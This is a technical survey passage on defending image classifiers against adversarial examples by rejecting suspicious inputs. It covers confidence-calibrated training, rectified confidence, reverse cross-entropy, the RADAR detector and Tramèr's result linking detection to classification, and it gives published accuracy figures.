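$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\, e_y + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1-\min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

The one-hot label $e_y$ puts all the probability on the correct class, and 1/*K* spreads it equally over all *K* classes. The weight λ falls from 1 for an unchanged image to 0 at the full budget. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes λ fall quickly. The table gives the resulting labels for ten classes.

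| Largest pixel change, as a share of the budget | λ | Target for the correct class | Target for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.904 | 0.914 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 25% | 0.056 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Half of each batch is clean images with their ordinary labels, so the network learns to be confident on the clean image and to lose almost all of that confidence within the first quarter of the budget.

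The aim is to make the network behave sensibly beyond the budget as well as within it. Ordinary adversarial training rewards high confidence in the correct class throughout the allowed neighbourhood of each input. The network can't extend that confidence indefinitely, because other classes have neighbourhoods of their own, so somewhere it has to switch from one confident answer to another. The training objective doesn't determine where, so the switch may come just past the budget, where a slightly stronger attack would produce a confident error. If predictions instead fade to uniform away from each input, the neighbourhoods of two classes can meet without conflict because the predictions are the same where they meet.

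Stutz and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and illustrate it by blending a handwritten 2 into a 7. An ordinary adversarially trained network stayed highly confident throughout, even on blends that resembled neither digit. The confidence-calibrated network soon dropped to nearly uniform predictions and became confident again only close to the 7.

They also prove that the softened label can remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness. In their example, two inputs with different labels are exactly ε apart, and one makes up 70% of the data. An attacker can turn either input into the other, so the best classifier under ordinary adversarial training gives both the majority label and gets the other 30% wrong. With the softened label, λ is 0 at that distance, so the attacked copies are labelled equally for both classes. The best classifier then gets both inputs right because only the clean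 copies affect which class it predicts.

### Results at a fixed threshold

For the main test, Stutz and colleagues set each network's threshold to keep 99% of the clean images it classified correctly. They ran up to seven kinds of attack with many restarts and kept the most confident adversarial example for each of 1,000 test images. Among images that passed the threshold in either clean or attacked form, the table gives the percentage for which a wrong prediction passed. Both kinds of training used the same limit on how much each pixel could change, and both left half of each batch clean.

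| Dataset and training | Attack used in training | Larger per-pixel budget | Euclidean budget | Few changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary adversarial | 1.7% | 100.0% | 81.5% | 23.9% |
| MNIST, confidence-calibrated | 7.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 14.8% |
| SVHN, ordinary adversarial | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% | 73.6% |
| SVHN, confidence-calibrated | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
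| CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 23.0% |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the method helped most against kinds of attack that neither network had trained on. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse against the training attack, and both failed when the attack's budget was doubled. Its error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, before thresholding, was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for ordinary adversarial training.

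The SVHN results suggest that the attacks had not reached the worst case. The best single run against the confidence-calibrated network produced errors on 23.6% of images, while all 84 runs together produced errors on 39.1%. For the ordinary network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that their network is harder to attack, but if different runs find errors on different images, a better search would probably find more.

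Pang, Zhang and colleagues (*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, 2021) later used the original code to train a confidence-calibrated network on CIFAR-10, and measured accuracy on the images that passed a threshold. Accuracy fell from 51.7% under 100-step PGD to 34.2% under a multi-target attack, which aims at different wrong classes in turn and doesn't take the threshold into account. The same change of attack lowered the accuracy of a TRADES network with a confidence threshold only slightly, from 57.6% to 53.7%.

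Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found a different problem on MNIST: for 99.3% of test images, a confidence-calibrated network rejected at least one perturbed version whose perturbation was no larger than 0.02. They also attacked the network with a budget of 0.4, and counted an image as safe if the network classified the clean version correctly and either rejected or correctly classified every attacked version. By this measure, 75.5% of images were safe, compared with the roughly 88% implied by the 11.9% error in the original test.

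The fading label largely explains these rejections. With the MNIST budget of 0.3 that Stutz and colleagues used in training, a change of 0.02 lowers λ to 0.50 and the target confidence to 0.55. The network is thus trained to lose confidence at that distance, even if it could still classify the image correctly. Chen and co-authors give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to take over. An attacker who only wants to interrupt the system could do so with very small changes.

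### Estimating the true-class probability

Pang, Zhang and co-authors chose to reject wrong predictions instead of attacked images, because an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model still classifies more than half of attacked images correctly. An ideal score would be the true-class probability, but computing it requires the correct label. They used this probability to measure how much a better score could help. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-18 networks under ten-step PGD, with thresholds that keep 95% of correctly classified images.

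| Network | No rejection | Threshold on confidence | Threshold on true-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 53.6% | 57.2% | 88.8% |

Confidence achieved only a tenth of the possible improvement for the adversarially trained network. When the thresholds also kept 95% of the attacked images that the network classified correctly, the confidence threshold rejected about 18% of the errors and the threshold on true-class probability rejected about 86%.

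The ideal score does better on the undefended network because that network's predictions are more confident. A wrong class with a probability of 0.95 leaves at most 0.05 for the true class, so errors are easy to separate from correct predictions. Adversarially trained networks are less confident, so correct and wrong predictions can overlap in score. For example, one image may be classified correctly with a probability of 0.35, while another is classified wrongly with a probability of 0.45 and has a probability of 0.40 for its true class.

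The overlap disappears if the detector first rejects every prediction with a confidence of 0.5 or less. Among the remaining predictions, the true-class probability is above 0.5 for correct ones and below 0.5 for wrong ones. This holds for any classifier and any input, clean or attacked.

To use this fact without the label, Pang and colleagues train a small extra network *A* to estimate what fraction of the confidence belongs to the true class. It reads the classifier's final features and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is

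$$R(x) = \text{confidence}(x)\cdot A(x)$$

The training loss pushes *R* towards the true-class probability, so the ideal value of *A* is the true-class probability divided by the confidence. If the prediction is correct, the confidence is the true-class probability, and *A* should be 1. If the classifier predicts a wrong class with probability 0.70 and gives the true class 0.20, *A* should be about 0.29, which brings *R* down to 0.20. The classifier and the extra network train together on attacked images.

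The guarantee holds even if *A* is off by as much as ξ/2, where ξ is less than 1. If the detector rejects every prediction whose confidence is 1/(2 − ξ) or less, every remaining correct prediction has *R* above 0.5 and every remaining wrong one has *R* below 0.5. For instance, if the error is at most 0.25, ξ is 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.667. A correct prediction at 0.70 then has *A* of at least 0.75, so *R* is at least 0.525. A wrong prediction at 0.70 leaves at most 0.30 for the true class, so the ideal *A* is at most 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The actual *A* is then at most 0.68, and *R* is at most 0.475.

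Nobody can check the error of *A* on a new image without knowing the image's label. An attacker can look for images where the error is large, and the theorem doesn't cover those. Pang and co-authors estimate how hard *A* is to learn by converting the problem into classification. Learning *A* to within 0.05 is roughly like a task with 20 classes, and they expect this to succeed on 70–90% of unperturbed CIFAR test images. Staying accurate under every allowed perturbation is much harder, and they compare it to training a certified classifier, which comes with a proof of robustness.

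In practice, replacing confidence with rectified confidence helped only slightly. Under 100-step PGD with ten restarts, accuracy on accepted images rose from 57.3% to 58.2%, and the AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors rose from 0.768 to 0.776. The method also did better than the baselines under five adaptive objectives that targeted both the classifier and the new score. Another adaptive attack searched for the smallest change that produced a wrong label with a score above the training median. That change was 3.8 times as large, in Euclidean distance, as the one needed to attack the classifier alone, compared with 2.8 and 3.2 times for two other trained rejectors.

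A much higher figure, 84.3% under AutoAttack, says little about rejecting attacked images, because AutoAttack returns the clean original when it fails.

### Scores trained for detection

An earlier method changes the loss on clean images and needs no attacks during training. Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, train the network to give the correct class a probability of zero and all wrong classes equal probabilities. They call this loss reverse cross-entropy. After training, they flip the sign of every logit, which makes the correct class the most probable. If a network with three classes gives an image of a panda logits of −6, 1 and 1, with −6 for the panda class, they become 6, −1 and −1, and the panda class gets a probability of 0.998.

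The new loss helps by keeping the probabilities of the wrong classes equal. If an attacker lowered the correct class until it tied with them, all ten classes in CIFAR-10 would have a probability of 0.1. The attack would be easy to detect if it stopped there, but not if it went on to push one wrong class well ahead. On CIFAR-10, the new loss raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.715 to 0.926 for the fast gradient sign method, but only from 0.000 to 0.007 for BIM and from 0.000 to 0.002 for a high-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack. Inputs from the last two attacks still almost always scored higher than clean ones.

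The proposed detector uses a different score, a density score of the kind Carlini and Wagner had already evaded. The new loss raised the detector's AUROC against the high-confidence attack from 0.754 to 0.918. Pang, Du and colleagues then attacked the classifier and the density score together, looking for misclassified inputs with a density score above the training median. On MNIST, the attack failed to reach that density for 77% of images after training with the new loss, compared with 1% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it failed for only 12%, compared with none after ordinary training.

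With the new loss, this attack also had to change CIFAR-10 images more, by a root mean square of 3.9 brightness levels per pixel (out of 255) instead of 1.3. Pang, Du and colleagues describe the resulting noise as visible. But the usual budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight levels at every pixel, about twice as much, so it would be risky to treat the increase as protection.

A defender can leave the classifier unchanged and adversarially train a separate detector. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) do this with RADAR in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. The detector is a second image network that labels each input clean or adversarial. It trains on equal numbers of clean images and images from an attack that fools both networks. The classifier's accuracy doesn't change, but the detector can still wrongly flag clean inputs as adversarial.

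Orthogonal PGD, the attack used in training, is designed to change the classifier's label and fool the detector without either goal interfering with the other. To change the label, it follows the classifier's gradient after removing the part that points along the detector's gradient. To fool the detector, it follows the detector's gradient after removing the part that points along the classifier's. Before retraining, the detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD, but orthogonal PGD reversed their scores almost completely.

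| Dataset | AUROC before RADAR | AUROC after RADAR | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

These are averages over six detectors with a budget of 16/255. The success rates use a threshold that gives 5% false alarms. A related attack that the detectors hadn't trained on gave nearly the same results.

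Tests at other budgets suggest that the success rates after retraining understate how often attacks could succeed. Lapid and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew, with success rates of up to 17% for some combinations of detector and budget. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't succeed less often. At 16/255, the attack must have missed perturbations that it could find with a smaller budget. The detectors may have learned to recognize the large perturbations they saw in training without becoming reliable against smaller ones.

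### A detector implies a classifier at half the distance

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to test such claims without designing a new attack. Tramèr proves that anyone with a robust detector for perturbations up to ε can build an equally robust classifier for perturbations up to ε/2. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every perturbed version within ε.

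The new classifier uses the detector's label for any input the detector accepts. For a rejected input, it searches within a distance of ε/2 for an input the detector accepts, and uses that input's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2. The search will find an accepted input, because the clean image is close enough. Any accepted input it finds is at most ε/2 from the attacked image, and so at most ε from the clean one. The detector is robust over that distance, so the label must be correct.

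The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits a bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two changed bits, because one or two changes never turn one valid message into the other. But if the receiver corrects errors by choosing the nearest valid message, it can correct only one changed bit.

A similar construction works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust up to distance ε/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. If the detector accepted a wrong label at distance ε from a clean image, the classifier would have to give the same wrong label at the halfway point, which contradicts its robustness. The detector also rejects clean images near a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the original classifier's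 accuracy under attack.

Neither construction is practical, because searching every input within a given distance is infeasible for a deep network. The lack of an equally strong practical classifier therefore does not rule out a strong detector. Tramèr argues for scepticism because nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, so its lower accuracy on new images seems to come from too little data, but the constructions need no additional data.

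To apply the theorem, Tramèr first converts a detector's published results into a robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy with rejection} \ \ge\ 1 - (\text{false alarms} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{clean errors})$$

One CIFAR-10 detector had a 20% false alarm rate and a 5% error rate on clean inputs, and it missed at most 19% of attacks within a Euclidean distance of 4. Subtracting these three rates from 100% leaves at least 56%, which would imply a classifier with that accuracy at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

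He checked 14 published detectors this way, and the results of 12 implied classifiers far better than any then available. The 12 included the early methods of Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose ImageNet results implied 76% accuracy at 5/255 when the best classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

The same calculation casts doubt on RADAR's results. On CIFAR-10, attacks at 16/255 succeeded 1% of the time on average, with 5% false alarms and about 7% clean errors in the classifiers. Robust accuracy with rejection would therefore be at least 87%, which implies a classifier that is 87% accurate under attack at 8/255. As late as 2023, Chen and colleagues wrote that the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models struggled to exceed 67%. Either RADAR implies a breakthrough in classification or the attacks on it were too weak,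 and the tests with smaller budgets suggest the latter.

Passing the check doesn't prove a claim is right. The CIFAR-10 detector based on random noise passed because its results implied 66% accuracy at 4/255, below the best classifier's 79%. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already found an attack that it never caught. Confidence-calibrated training also passes. Its 52.2% error for a Euclidean budget of 2 implies at most about 48% accuracy at a distance of 1, which is plausible given that Tramèr lists classifiers with 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35.

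The theorem also requires error rates at a fixed threshold, because an AUROC alone doesn't give a useful bound. Among certified defences, a classifier got 39% of CIFAR-10 images right at a perturbation of 4/255, and a detector reached a similar 37% at 8/255. Rejection therefore seems to help mainly by extending the same accuracy to about twice the perturbation.

### Rejecting large changes but not small ones

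Chen and colleagues use a similar construction to limit how often a detector rejects slightly altered images. They start with an ordinary classifier and reject inputs within a chosen distance of its decision boundary. Suppose the attack budget is 8/255, the rejection distance is 2/255, and the classifier labels an image correctly under any change of up to 6/255. A change of up to 4/255 leaves the image more than 2/255 from the boundary, so the detector accepts it with the correct label. A change of 8/255 can move the image past the boundary, but by no more than 2/255, so the detector rejects it.

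With a rejection distance of 4/255, the classifier would need to be robust only up to 4/255, as in Tramèr's construction, but the detector might then reject almost any altered image. The choice of distance is therefore a tradeoff between resisting large changes and still giving useful answers for images with small ones. Chen and colleagues built a practical defence on this idea by combining adversarial training with a check on whether an input's prediction is consistent. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a combined loss for errors and unnecessary rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, under both familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

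More recent detectors also benefit from a robust classifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the classifier's margins to detect attacks and can certify some of its rejections. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both improved the balance between detections and false alarms without any change to the detector. The paper's explanation is that robust training enlarges the margins on clean images, whereas low confidence on clean images causes some score reversals.

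*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) adds a detector that checks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under an adaptive attack, an adversarially trained classifier got 55.9% of predictions right. Counting rejected attacks as successes for the defense raised this to 83.1%, but that figure doesn't account for false alarms on clean images.

The detector rejected 73% of attacked images in that test. Together with the two accuracies, this implies that it rejected about 62% of the attacks that fooled the classifier and 82% of those that did not. Because it rejected failed attacks more often than successful ones, it withheld many answers that would have been correct. With a much weaker classifier, only 6.8% accurate under attack, it rejected about 76% of successful attacks.

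*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) studies learners that face a sequence of inputs chosen by an adversary and may decline to answer. The goal is to make no wrong predictions while provably limiting how often the learner abstains.
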